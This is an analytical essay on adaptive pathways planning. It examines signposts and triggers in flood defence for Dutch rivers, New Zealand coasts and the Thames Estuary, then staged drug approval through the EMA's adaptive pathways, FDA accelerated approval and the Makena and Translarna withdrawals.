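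One tipping point can also have several triggers, because the lead time depends on which action comes next. Suppose a region can respond to the failure of its dike either by moving a town, which takes 30 years, or by adding temporary barriers, which takes five. The trigger for moving the town comes 25 years before the trigger for the barriers. If officials do nothing at the first trigger, they have in effect chosen the barriers, perhaps without noticing. Earlier actions can also shorten the lead time. For example, raising the dike takes less time if its foundations can already carry a higher one.

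### Signals that are both early and reliable

The policy's own target is often a poor signpost to monitor. Some Dutch river dikes must withstand a water level that has a 1-in-1,250 chance of occurring in any year. If climate change doubles this chance, the probability of at least one such flood in 30 years rises from 2.4% to 4.7%. The records would most likely show no flood of that size either way, so anyone who watched only for such floods would learn almost nothing about whether the risk had changed.

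Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that measure how well a policy is performing, such as flood damage, from those that measure outside conditions, such as sea level or river flow. Outside conditions usually show a trend earlier because fewer other things affect them, but damage figures are more convincing because they concern what the authorities are responsible for. They recommend monitoring both kinds and judging each signpost by whether it is measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to the institutions that must act on it. One simple way to get an earlier signal is to count a more frequent event. For example, the Dutch storm-surge barriers seldom close, but alarms that they may have to close are more common.

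To see how early a signal could come, the researchers generated artificial weather records with and without strong climate change and looked for the year in which a statistical test could tell them apart. For the rainfall deficit, the yearly shortfall of rain against evaporation, half the records with climate change showed a significant trend by some time between 2025 and 2035. For average summer river flow, half did so by some time between 2035 and 2045. A trend in winter flood peaks is hard to detect, but summer flow might serve as a warning of river floods because the same scenario has both lower summer flows and higher winter peaks. This works only if summer flows and winter peaks are linked in the real climate as they are in the scenario.

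Waiting longer makes a signal more reliable but leaves less time to act on it. A government could spend money unnecessarily because of a false alarm, or leave people unprotected by missing a real change. The researchers suggest that the strength of evidence required should depend on the decision. They would call a signal strong if there were less than a 5% chance of seeing such a trend without any real change, and weak if that chance were as high as 25%. A weak signal can justify research or preparations, but building a large flood defence normally requires a strong one. If the defence takes 20 to 30 years to build and being late would be disastrous, though, a government may have to act on a weak signal that agrees with the projections, or decide without waiting for any signal.

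Coastal researchers in New Zealand dealt with the rarity of extreme floods in another way, by counting smaller ones. They set the tipping point at five floods in ten years that reach a level which now has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Their trigger is five floods in ten years at a lower level, which now has a 5% chance, and their early signal is five at a level that now has an 18% chance. As the sea rises, floods should reach each level more often, starting with the lowest.

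They calculated when this would happen at six places in New Zealand under three scenarios of sea-level rise. In the median case, the signal comes in the ten years starting in 2030, the trigger in the ten years starting in 2043, and the tipping point in the ten years starting in 2054. That leaves 11 years between trigger and tipping point, about as long as the Environment Agency now allows just for planning the downstream walls on the Thames. The estimates are uncertain enough to overlap. The researchers had high confidence (80%) that the signal would come before the tipping point, but only medium confidence (50%) that the trigger would.

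They could make the trigger safer by choosing a lower flood level, but that might force people to move or build decades before they had to. The researchers concluded that it is hard to avoid both errors using physical measurements alone. They suggested adding social and economic signposts, such as insurers withdrawing cover.

The numbers chosen for New Zealand do not work everywhere. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, tides account for most of the variation in sea level, so a rare high water is only slightly higher than a common one. A small rise in sea level therefore makes the rare event frequent, and the signal, trigger and tipping point come close together. New Zealand's early signal is already occurring in both places. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, where storm surges matter more, the tipping point comes much later under the New Zealand definition. But surges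 there can do so much damage that a community would probably want to act after fewer of them.

### When the method is worth using

Haasnoot and colleagues, who developed the method, consider it unsuitable if there is little uncertainty or only one option. There must also be enough time to carry out an action and let it take effect before conditions change too much, and AI may develop too quickly for that. Monitoring must be able to detect the trend, and planners need several possible actions or one that they can carry out in stages. The method is most useful when the first action will stop being adequate within the planning period and when early choices restrict later ones.

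It is hard to say how much better these plans are than ordinary ones. The 2013 paper quotes an earlier warning that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following a single plan over time proves little without a competing plan to compare it with. The Waas and IJsselmeer examples show that analysts can carry out the steps and get sensible results, but not that a government would do better using the method than using its own judgement.

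### A plan that binds nobody

By itself, the method produces an advisory plan. Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed 238 publications on adaptive pathways and found that 18 identified indicators to monitor and 13 defined values that would trigger the next action, typically for use in models. Without such values, a pathways map shows what a government could do later but not when it should act.

A plan with triggers usually leaves the next action open. On the Waas, low flows might show that small-scale dredging is about to fail, but the government would still have to choose among three successors. It could also do more research or reassess the whole plan. The developers want this freedom because a single fixed sequence could not adapt to what people learn. If a law required the government to choose once the trigger was reached, the plan would become a forced decision. To make the switch automatic,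 the government would have to name the successor in advance, giving up some of the flexibility that the map was meant to preserve.

American law allows agencies to write adaptive plans for managing water, but courts have rejected some that didn't specify how the agency would meet its legal duties. Haasnoot and colleagues report that few pathways plans have been carried out in full, and conclude that implementation depends on suitable institutions, long-term funding and political will.

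The method was designed to deal with uncertainty about the world, and it offers little protection against time inconsistency. The 2024 review notes that many pathways studies take the viewpoint of a single planner who acts for the good of all. Such a planner will want to build the dike when the trigger is reached, but a government that would rather spend the money elsewhere can keep the plan and loosen the target. In the IJsselmeer calculation, accepting more frequent shortages delayed the tipping point by about twenty years.

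## Have adaptive pathways changed course when the evidence changed?

Thames Estuary 2100 is one of the few pathways plans old enough to have had a full review. The first version came out in 2012 and the revised version in April 2023. In the revision, the Environment Agency brought two of the plan's main deadlines forward, although neither water levels nor barrier closures had reached their limits. A government that regretted its promises could have used the review to put off expensive work.

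### What the agency measured

The plan requires the five-year and ten-year reviews, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) gives the results for the first decade. The ten indicators are sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the Thames Barrier, people and property, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk.

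At Southend, the sea rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. The recent rate was close to what the original plan had projected. Most river flows had increased over 30 years, though they vary so much that the agency could not rule out chance. The area's population had grown by 14% since 2009, to 1.42 million, and the value of its homes had grown by 61%, to £321 billion.

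One measure had fallen below its target. The agency wants at least 98% of the estuary's roughly 3,000 walls and embankments to be in the required condition, but 97.5% were, down from 98.6% five years earlier. The agency responded by giving priority to repairing its own substandard walls and promising to work with the owners of the rest.

### The winter of fifty closures

Between mid-2013 and mid-2014, the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, the plan's limit for the yearly average. The agency did not treat this as a trigger. It told the climate news site Carbon Brief that the figures "should be taken as an average over time" (*Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans*).

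This was a reasonable answer. Carbon Brief's *Risk and uncertainty* reports that 38 of that winter's first 43 closures were to relieve river flooding and only five were to keep out the tide. The barrier closed 74 times in the 2010s, or about seven times a year, according to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*. Without that winter, the average would have been below three.

Using an average reduces false alarms but delays the response to real change. If closures jumped from seven a year to 60 and stayed there, a ten-year average would not pass 50 until the ninth year. It is also debatable whether closures have been increasing. Carbon Brief saw a steady increase, from four closures in the 1980s to 35 in the 1990s and more than 100 between 2000 and early 2014, but in 2021 the agency found no statistically significant increase in the yearly numbers.

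The agency therefore projects when the average will reach 50, based on the expected height of spring tides (the highest regular tides of the month), rather than waiting for the count to get there. That projection sets the deadline for raising the upstream walls, so the deadline can move even if the barrier is closing no more often than before.

### Why the dates moved

| Step | 2012 plan | Revised plan |
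|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls, first stage | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls, first stage | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's successor | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the successor working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls, second stage | 2100 | 2090 |

The schedule for the upstream walls changed because the agency changed two inputs to its calculation. The Met Office published new climate projections in 2018, and the agency adopted the highest scenario, in which the sea at Southend rises by 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. The agency also raised its estimate of how high spring tides already are. Both changes bring forward the year the barrier would reach its limit.

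The sea would have to rise by an average of about 13 millimetres a year after 2018 to get that high by 2100, more than three times the recent rate. The agency does not present this as the most likely outcome, but it recommends planning for high scenarios where a flood could do extreme damage, as it could in London. The new deadline therefore depends on both new science and how cautious the agency wants to be.

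The agency attributed the earlier milestones to "accelerating sea level rise" in its announcement, reprinted in Farming News' *Thames Estuary 2100*. Sea level rise is accelerating, but the original plan had allowed for roughly the rate seen so far. The changes were in the forecast of later acceleration and the estimate of today's tides.

Downstream, the higher projection pointed to an earlier deadline, but the agency had also lowered its estimate of today's extreme storm tide, which pointed to a later one. In 2021 it thought work on the walls might be delayed beyond 2040. After further studies, it kept the original deadline.

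The decision about the barrier moved because the Environment Agency now allows thirty years between the choice and a working barrier, instead of twenty, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction starts. The sea-level forecast did not affect this change.

The Environment Agency reopened the choice of successor to the Thames Barrier because of costs. The 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the barrier where it stands, at Woolwich, or building a new one downstream at Long Reach. After redoing the economic analysis, the agency now rates four options as nearly equal: the original two, a new barrier at Gravesend Reach, and an upgraded barrier combined with marshes that would store flood water. The other three options include locks and a second set of gates, and the agency cannot justify their cost on present projections. However, it expects London to need a barrier with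 locks and a second set of gates by 2120, whichever option it chooses first.

To keep its options open, the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. It has marked out areas of interest of 4 square kilometres around Long Reach and 7 square kilometres around Gravesend, and it wants the land secured by 2050.

The agency made these changes while staying on the same pathway, which it concluded was still the right one. It left the required wall heights as they were, but changed the timing of some decision points and reopened a few options that it had expected to rule out.

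### Who has to pay

The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the programme will cost about £16.2 billion between 2023 and 2100. The estimate has risen by about half since 2012 because of inflation, faster deterioration of the defences than expected, and better information about their condition. The government's flood-defence grant will not cover the full cost, and it is conditional on the agency obtaining contributions from those who benefit, such as businesses, landowners and infrastructure companies.

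Wall owners are responsible for meeting the deadlines. In *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*, the Environment Agency expects owners downstream to have adapted their defences by 2040 and owners upstream by 2050. In most of London, an 1879 Act allows the agency to maintain a neglected wall to a specified level and condition and charge the owner. Outside that area, it has no express power to make owners maintain their walls, though it can ask for a contribution when it does the work itself.

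The wall deadlines are therefore close to an advisory plan, though a stronger legal power backs them in London. The choice of a new barrier is nearer to a forced decision, because the agency has named itself as the body that must choose and has set a date. But it has not yet found the money. In 2023 it promised an investment strategy by 2025 that would propose how to pay for the barrier. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the agency was still "exploring options for funding", according to Rosanes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*.

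### A successor that may be needed sooner

The same Financial Times report cast doubt on the 2070 date. According to The Greenwich Wire's (2026) account of it, senior agency officials had told ministers that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than expected. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion, more than the agency's published estimate for the entire programme, of which the barrier is only one part.

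If a barrier takes 30 years to build and must be in operation by some point between 2050 and 2060, the agency needed to decide on it between 2020 and 2030. If the agency waited until the plan's deadline of 2040, the barrier would be ready in 2070, ten to twenty years late. Even with a 20-year lead time, the agency would have to decide at some point between 2030 and 2040.

The officials' forecast may also undermine the 2050 deadline for raising the upstream walls. They reportedly expect closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before that deadline. Rosanes also reports that some people in the agency doubt the upstream work is feasible, given how many landowners would have to take part.

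The totals published so far do not show such a steep rise. The barrier was nearing its 200th closure in early 2021, and Rosanes counts more than 221 by August 2026. If the counts are about right, it has been closing four or five times a year. The forecast could still be correct, because closures can rise quickly once ordinary high tides approach the top of the walls.

The agency also plans to reduce the number of closures by no longer closing the barrier for smaller river floods from 2035. This will prolong the barrier's life, but communities in west London that now benefit from those closures will need other protection by then. In *Before the flood*, the sea-level researcher Ivan Haigh estimates that the barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if closures for river floods continued. If the agency stops them, improves its forecasts and raises the walls, he is "fairly confident"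 that the barrier can last until 2050 or 2060. The officials reportedly gave ministers the same later dates, which in Haigh's estimate depend on the planned measures succeeding.

The Environment Agency confirmed on the record only that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the Thames Barrier. It had published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review on 6 August 2026, according to the update log of its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The next review of the whole plan is due to start by 2030.

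### New Zealand's missing decision-maker

New Zealand has used pathways planning for more than a decade, mainly through local councils. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025) reviews that experience and describes progress in designing monitoring systems and triggers, planning how to move people away from the coast in stages, and using games to prepare officials for uncertainty. These are mostly advances in planning, and the review opens by noting that "concrete pre-emptive action is elusive", even though people have information about the likely impacts.

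Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island, shows how a careful plan can stall. Three councils worked with technical experts, residents and Māori groups with authority over the land to draw up a strategy to 2120 for the most populated stretch of the bay's coast, with short-, medium- and long-term pathways. But the councils were frustrated that the work "now risks stalling at the implementation phase", according to a government case study quoted in the local magazine BayBuzz.

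The main obstacle was that nobody had a clear duty to act. Responsibility for coastal hazards was spread over three Acts and a national policy statement, and the councils could not agree on who should lead. The Ministry for the Environment's case study, *Challenges with implementing the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120*, compares the arguments for giving primary responsibility to the regional council or to the city and district councils. It also suggests that central government write principles for who pays, consider contributing itself, and connect the law on council budgets more closely with the law on land use.

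Better triggers would not have solved this problem. Even if the councils had agreed on exactly how many floods should trigger building a sea wall, they would still have had to argue about which council should build it and whose ratepayers should fund it. In the terms used for the Thames, Hawke's Bay had an advisory plan with no settled owner for its later steps.

The order of the steps makes delay more likely. Councils using the method generally begin with short-term, often temporary measures that leave later options open, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Councils favour DAPP to get on with adaptation at the local level*. This is sensible when the future is uncertain, but it means a council can follow its plan for years before reaching an expensive or unpopular step, such as moving a neighbourhood. Early compliance is therefore weak evidence of what the council will do when it reaches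 that step.

The Netherlands has firmer institutions for adaptive planning. The Delta Programme, its national programme for flood protection and fresh water, has a commissioner, a dedicated fund and an annual report to parliament. It adopted its main strategies in 2014 and reviews them every six years. The first review, in 2020, largely kept them, and the second was due in 2026. The schedule forces the government to reconsider its strategies, and the fund removes one of the obstacles that held up Hawke's Bay. But a review that largely kept the strategies is weak evidence about whether the government would abandon one when it had to.

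### Triggers and review dates

The Thames record suggests that officials following pathways plans change course because a scheduled review forces a decision, rather than because a signpost has reached its trigger. The Thames Barrier's 50 closures in 2013–14 did not change any deadline. The 2023 revisions came from a scheduled review and were based on new projections, costs and lead times.

The same record can be read more favourably. Because lead times are so long, the agency has to act on a forecast of when the threshold will be reached. Updating that forecast is then part of reading the signpost, and a working rule should move the deadline when the forecast changes. On this view, the trigger and the review are parts of one mechanism, and the large responses on the Thames are not yet due.

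This reading is right about the lead times, but it leaves the agency a good deal of discretion. The agency chose which climate scenario to use, under guidance it had written itself, and decided how much time to allow for planning. Another agency could have made defensible choices that left the upstream deadline well after 2050. The dates therefore depend on judgements the agency makes again at each review.

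Planners can answer that a review date is a commitment. An agency that must publish its indicators every five years cannot quietly forget the plan, and it must publicly justify relaxing a deadline. The agency did publish a measure that had missed its target, and it tightened the deadlines it changed. Closures had not risen significantly, which would have given officials an excuse to delay if they had wanted one.

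But the agency gave up little by setting stricter deadlines in 2023, because the nearest was 17 years away and other owners were responsible for much of the work. Agreeing to review a plan is also much easier than paying for what the review recommends. The review finished slightly late, as the agency had promised the updated plan for 2022. Without a comparable estuary managed by ordinary judgement, we cannot tell how much of the 2023 revision the agency would have made anyway after the Met Office published its new projections.

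The interval between reviews can also delay a new barrier. The last full review took more than two years to turn monitoring results into a revised plan. If the next one starts in 2030 and takes as long, new deadlines will appear in about 2032, and a barrier that takes 30 years to build would not be ready until about 2062 if work began then. The agency can review the plan earlier, and ministers who believe the officials' forecast could choose a new barrier before the next review, but the plan does not oblige them to choose until 2040.

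## What happened when drug regulators approved medicines in stages?

The Thames planners have not yet had to take the most expensive steps in their plan. Drug regulators reach the equivalent steps much sooner. Since 1992 in the United States and 2006 in the European Union, regulators have allowed some medicines onto the market on early evidence, provided that the maker runs a further trial to confirm that the medicine helps. If the trial fails, the regulator can withdraw the medicine. Enough of these trials have now failed that we can see how readily regulators withdraw medicines.

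### Replacing the "magic moment"

Companies normally test a new medicine on people in three phases. They use the first two, which are fairly small, to check safety, find the right dose and look for early signs of an effect. Phase III is larger and usually compares the medicine with a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator then makes a single yes-or-no decision. Eichler (2012), a doctor at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, called this decision "The Magic Moment" in slides titled *Adaptive Licensing*. Hardly anyone outside a trial can get the drug before approval, but use spreads quickly afterwards, and the new patients' experience adds little to the evidence.

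*Adaptive licensing* (Eichler and colleagues, 2012) proposed spreading the approval decision over several steps. *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) described the steps in more detail. Under this proposal, the regulator first licenses the drug for a small group, typically people with no good alternative, often based on smaller trials. Before that first licence, everyone involved agrees on what evidence to gather next from further trials and records of ordinary care. The regulator reviews the licence several times as results come in, and widens it to more patients or narrows it.

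This is a state-contingent rule, with the result of the next study as the signpost. But the proposal sets out the studies more firmly than the regulator's responses to them. It doesn't specify in advance which result would lead the regulator to narrow the licence, or by how much.

The main argument for early access is that some patients would otherwise miss out. Someone with a progressive disease can benefit from a new drug only between diagnosis and the point at which treatment comes too late. If about the same number of people fall ill each year, each year of delay means that one year's worth of patients lose their chance, whether the disease progresses over months or decades. Eichler and colleagues conclude that people with slow diseases have as good a claim to early access as people with fast ones. The argument depends on the drug working, so they want the speed of access to depend on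 how likely the drug is to succeed. The expected benefits must still outweigh the expected harms at every stage, but how sure the regulator has to be of this changes.

Eichler's slides also listed obstacles. Companies might not commit to the later studies, and patients might not join a trial, where they risked getting the placebo, once they could get the drug from a doctor. Both concerns came up again in the cases below.

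### The European pilot

In March 2014, the EMA invited companies to submit medicines that were still in development. It wanted products that could start with a very restricted group of patients and move to wider ones, with a binding plan for gathering evidence after the first licence. The agency received 62 applications and chose 18 for detailed meetings. Six of these received formal joint advice from the EMA and the national bodies that assess whether a treatment is worth paying for, and a seventh received ordinary scientific advice. According to the EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, the agency judged most of the proposals unsuitable and advised the companies to follow the traditional route.

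The agency concluded that regulators, patients, doctors and assessment bodies could agree on a plan covering a medicine's whole life. It also found that it needed more help from patients in choosing candidates, sounder methods for collecting data from ordinary care, and possibly advice on prices from the organizations that pay for medicines. But the pilot ended before any of its drugs had a licence, so it could not test whether a regulator would narrow a licence when the plan required it.

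By then adaptive licensing had become "adaptive pathways". Some of those involved thought "licensing" was too narrow, because a patient's access to a drug also depends on who pays for it and how doctors prescribe it. The EMA described adaptive pathways as a way of using the tools it already had, chiefly the conditional licence, and no new kind of licence followed. *Legal Foundations of Adaptive Licensing* (Oye, Baird and colleagues, 2013) summarises an April 2012 workshop at which past and present attorneys from the American, European and Singaporean regulators found that existing statutes gave them the authority they needed, and only the Canadian attorney saw gaps.

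### Can a regulator take back an early yes?

Critics thought the first step would be easy and the later ones would not happen. Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016), in *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation*, pointed out that nearly half of the drugs that succeed in phase II go on to fail in phase III, mostly because they are unsafe or don't work. They inferred that a drug approved after phase II has an even chance of being unsafe, ineffective or both. That figure covers all kinds of drugs, though, whereas the EMA intended to "pick the winners", meaning drugs with especially good early results. Davis and colleagues' partial answer was that small, short trials tend to exaggerate effects, so some of the best-looking early results will be flukes.

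Davis and colleagues' other objections concerned what happens after approval. They cited evaluations of conditionally approved drugs in the EU, which found that confirmatory studies took a median of four years and that half of them finished only after substantial delays. The EMA had approved bedaquiline, a drug for resistant tuberculosis, although trial data pointed to a fivefold increase in the risk of death. It had given the company until 2022 to report on long-term deaths. Doctors can be slow to give up a treatment even after a large trial has contradicted it. Davis and colleagues also doubted that regulators lacked the legal tools to act, and blamed a culture that tolerates harm from drugs with little benefit.

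The EMA had already answered many of these points two months earlier in *Adaptive pathways* (2016), a reply to a letter from a group that included four of the article's five authors. It rejected the charge that companies ignored their obligations, citing a 2011 agency-led study that rated compliance as generally very good. This does not fully answer the objection, because a company can carry out every study it owes and still finish years late. The agency conceded that doctors had not always followed warnings in the past, but argued that newer plans for managing risk were working better. Davis and colleagues replied that the evidence for this came from two fairly small surveys.

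The critics and the EMA agreed on more than their tone suggested. The critics wanted the plan for later evidence to be legally binding on everyone before the first licence was granted. The EMA agreed in principle, but said EU law could bind only the company holding the licence. A regulator could therefore require the company to run a study, but the plan would not require doctors or health systems to act on the result.

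The EMA and its critics still disagreed about how far to trust data from ordinary care. In observational studies, doctors and patients choose the treatment, so the people who take a drug may differ from those who don't in ways that affect the outcome. The EMA wanted to use such data alongside randomized trials. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care complained that neither the agency nor the industry had a worked-out plan for using the data, according to Medical Xpress' *Adaptive pathways* (2016).

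### Two schemes with legal force

Under the American scheme, called accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate measure, which can be observed sooner than the benefit patients care about. The surrogate must be reasonably likely to predict that benefit. For a cancer drug, the surrogate might be tumour shrinkage, and the benefit would be living longer or feeling better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, under the law the FDA "may withdraw" the approval through an expedited procedure, but is not required to.

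The EU's conditional marketing authorisation lasts for one year. To keep it, the company must apply for renewal six months before it runs out. The EMA's medicines committee then has 90 days to give an opinion on whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, and the European Commission makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006), the licence does not end automatically after a year if the company applied in time, but stays valid until the Commission decides. The stated purpose is to keep medicines from leaving the market for any reason except public health.

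In that form, the European scheme requires a decision every year. According to PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, the committee may also conclude that the company's obligations or their deadlines should change.

### What became of the cancer drugs

Most accelerated approvals in the United States have been for cancer drugs. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, collected the 129 accelerated approvals for cancer between 2013 and 2023 and checked what the confirmatory trials had found. Each approval covers one use of one drug, since the same drug may treat several cancers. Forty-six of the approvals, all from 2013 to 2017, were more than five years old.

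| Outcome for the 46 approvals | Share |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 22% |
| Confirmatory trial still going | 15% |

The trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 approvals (43%), but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. At least nine of the conversions therefore went to drugs that had not shown either benefit. This is possible because the FDA can accept another surrogate measure as confirmation. Liu and colleagues found that 60% of all the conversions in the study relied on a surrogate measure.

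The timing figures in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) complicate the critics' account. Over the 2013–2017 period, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years, about six times the time to conversion, to 3.6 years. The time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to the same 3.6. Some of the improvement may be an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 had not been on the market long enough for anyone to record a ten-year withdrawal, and seven of the 46 trials had still not finished after a median of 6.3 years. Even so, the change is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that regulators can get faster at acting on bad results.

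Early approval also helps patients, and any judgement on late withdrawals has to count that benefit. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers 90 cancer drug approvals. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65, took these drugs before the FDA would otherwise have allowed them on the market. The researchers estimate that these patients gained about 76,000 years of life and that Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year gained.

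Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the survival gains. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use in which it lengthens survival, and 17%, about 30,000 people, received one for a use that later lost its approval. The study estimated who took which drug for which cancer from one insurer's records, and it measured only survival, so it leaves out any relief of symptoms. Still, it gives a fair idea of what would have happened if regulators had waited for proof: about 30,000 people would have avoided drugs that later lost approval for that use, but patients would have had to wait for three very good ones.

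*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. In records of ordinary care, patients with solid tumours did better on most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied than on existing treatments. The paper suggests that regulators may need to look beyond randomized trials to confirm a benefit in relatively rare conditions. Three of its four authors work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs, and Davis and colleagues trusted this kind of evidence least.

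### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In a trial published in 2003, 36.3% of women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear, but they had not designed it to show whether fewer babies died or fell ill. In February 2011, the FDA granted accelerated approval on the basis that a baby born later would probably be healthier, and required a second trial to check this.

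The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women as the first. It found no significant difference in the babies' health or in births before 32, 35 or 37 weeks. The trial therefore did not confirm the hoped-for benefit or repeat the effect that had led to the drug's approval.

On 5 October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw Makena. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, describes what followed. The company asked for a hearing nine days later and, after an extension, had submitted its evidence by 4 December. The FDA took until August 2021 to grant the hearing. The acting commissioner stepped aside because of earlier work on the drug, and another official took over. The two sides then spent more than a year arguing over documents, the choice of outside experts and the questions to put to them. The three-day hearing took place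 in October 2022.

At the hearing, the company agreed that the second trial had not verified a benefit to babies. That was one of two grounds for withdrawal, either of which was enough. Two years after the proposal, the company and the FDA's staff agreed that the trigger had been reached but disagreed about how to respond. The company argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, many of them outside the United States, and it proposed keeping Makena available to a higher-risk group while it ran another study. The FDA's staff objected that the company had chosen this group only after seeing the results.

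The expert committee voted 15–0 that the trial had not verified the benefit, 13–1 with one abstention that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective, and 14–1 against leaving it on the market during a new trial. The member who abstained pointed out that nobody had shown the drug to be ineffective either. Several others agreed but still voted no, because the question was whether the evidence showed that it worked.

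The FDA removed Makena and its generic versions on 6 April 2023, twelve years after approving it and two and a half years after proposing to withdraw it. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the agency had formally forced out a drug with an accelerated approval. In every earlier case, the company had given way once the FDA made its intentions clear. Makena is an extreme case, but it shows how long a company can resist withdrawal under rules that other companies also knew.

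### Translarna

Translarna is a treatment for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that gradually destroys the muscles. The EU gave it a conditional licence in July 2014. The first confirmatory study failed, but its results suggested that boys whose walking was already getting steadily worse might respond better. In 2016, the EMA's committee asked for a second study concentrating on them.

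That study enrolled 360 patients, 185 of them in the group of interest. After 18 months, the distance these boys could walk in six minutes had fallen by about 82 metres on Translarna and 90 metres on placebo. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.36). In September 2023, the committee advised against renewing the licence.

The committee had to advise against renewal three more times. The company asked for a re-examination, and the committee confirmed its view in January 2024. In May, the Commission returned the question and asked whether additional data from ordinary care might change the answer. Meanwhile, a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in another case had led the EMA to convene a new group of expert advisers, and the assessment went back to an earlier stage. The committee advised against renewal again in June and confirmed that advice after the company asked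 for another re-examination. The Commission refused renewal on 28 March 2025, eighteen months after the first negative opinion. The licence remained valid until then, as EMA (2024) told patients during the process.

Much of the argument was about observational data. Boys in a registry of Translarna patients lost the ability to walk about 3.5 years later than boys in an older registry who had not taken the drug. To a parent, that matters more than eight metres in a walking test. But the Translarna group was more recent and had benefited from better care, including physiotherapy. EMA (2024) also noted that the patients' mutations differed and questioned how the comparison had adjusted for steroids, the main treatment for the disease. The committee decided that the registries could not outweigh two failed trials. Davis and colleagues had warned of disputes over observational data, but they expected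 companies to attack unfavourable data, not to use favourable data to defend a drug against unfavourable randomized trials, as this company did.

Even the refusal did not end access everywhere. PTC Therapeutics (2025), which makes Translarna, reported that the Commission had pointed to provisions under which individual countries could allow continued use. The company said it would approach them one by one. France stopped reimbursing the drug in June 2025, according to the Institut de Myologie's *DMD* (2025). The drug remained available in Britain, which no longer follows the Commission's decisions.

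### Why the tightening step comes late

In a staged scheme, regulators relax restrictions by approving a drug early or widening its licence, and tighten them by narrowing or withdrawing the licence. The tightening is supposed to balance the relaxing, but different people have to push for each. The company asks for early approval or a wider licence, assembles the evidence and has a strong incentive to move quickly, usually with patients' support. The regulator has to build the case for narrowing or withdrawing the licence, and the company and some of the same patients may oppose it.

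Evidence from trials run after approval is often late. A company that is already selling the drug gains little from finishing a trial that might end its sales, and patients have less reason to take part. At the Makena hearing, the patient representative said that if she were offered a place in a trial while the drug was on the market, she "would find a way to get it." Another member worried that withdrawal would instead make women doubt the drug and avoid any trial, which is an argument for doing the study before approval.

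When results do arrive, they rarely rule out all benefit. In both cases, someone found a group of patients who might still be helped. Testing such a group can be good science, and the EMA itself asked for the second Translarna study. But an uncertain result thereby kept the drug on sale for several more years while the company ran that study.

Before approval, nobody knows which patients an early licence would help or harm, but ten years later particular families believe that a drug is keeping their sons walking, and they can tell the regulator so. The EMA's committee heard from parents repeatedly. An official who planned in 2014 to withdraw Translarna if it failed might honestly feel differently after those meetings. That change of view is close to time inconsistency, though it may also be a sensible response to what the official has learned.

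Hearings and appeals then add more delay. They are needed because a regulator can be wrong, and withdrawing a useful drug does harm. But the drug stays on sale throughout, so each extra month brings the company another month of revenue, even if it expects to lose.

### Moving the trial forward

Congress changed the American accelerated approval scheme in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. The new procedure did not apply to Makena, because the FDA had begun proceedings to withdraw it before the law passed.

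Requiring companies to start confirmatory trials early addresses the cause of much of the delay. Patients join before they can get the drug elsewhere, and the company commits its money while it still needs the regulator's initial approval. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a 2025 analysis, supports this approach. Companies finished confirmatory trials sooner when they had started them before approval. But they also finished sooner when the early evidence showed a larger benefit, so part of the difference may be that the companies that started early had better drugs. Requiring every company to start early might therefore shorten the wait by less than the comparison suggests.

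It is harder to tell whether the law has made withdrawals faster. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the changes let the agency withdraw approval "when appropriate, more quickly" (Medical Xpress, 2024). But Naci and colleagues studied approvals up to 2020, and the drugs that Liu and colleagues could follow for five years were approved in 2017 or earlier. Commentary on JD Supra inferred from the length of the Makena dispute that even companies without an early trial would probably still get an adequate chance to propose solutions before losing their approval.

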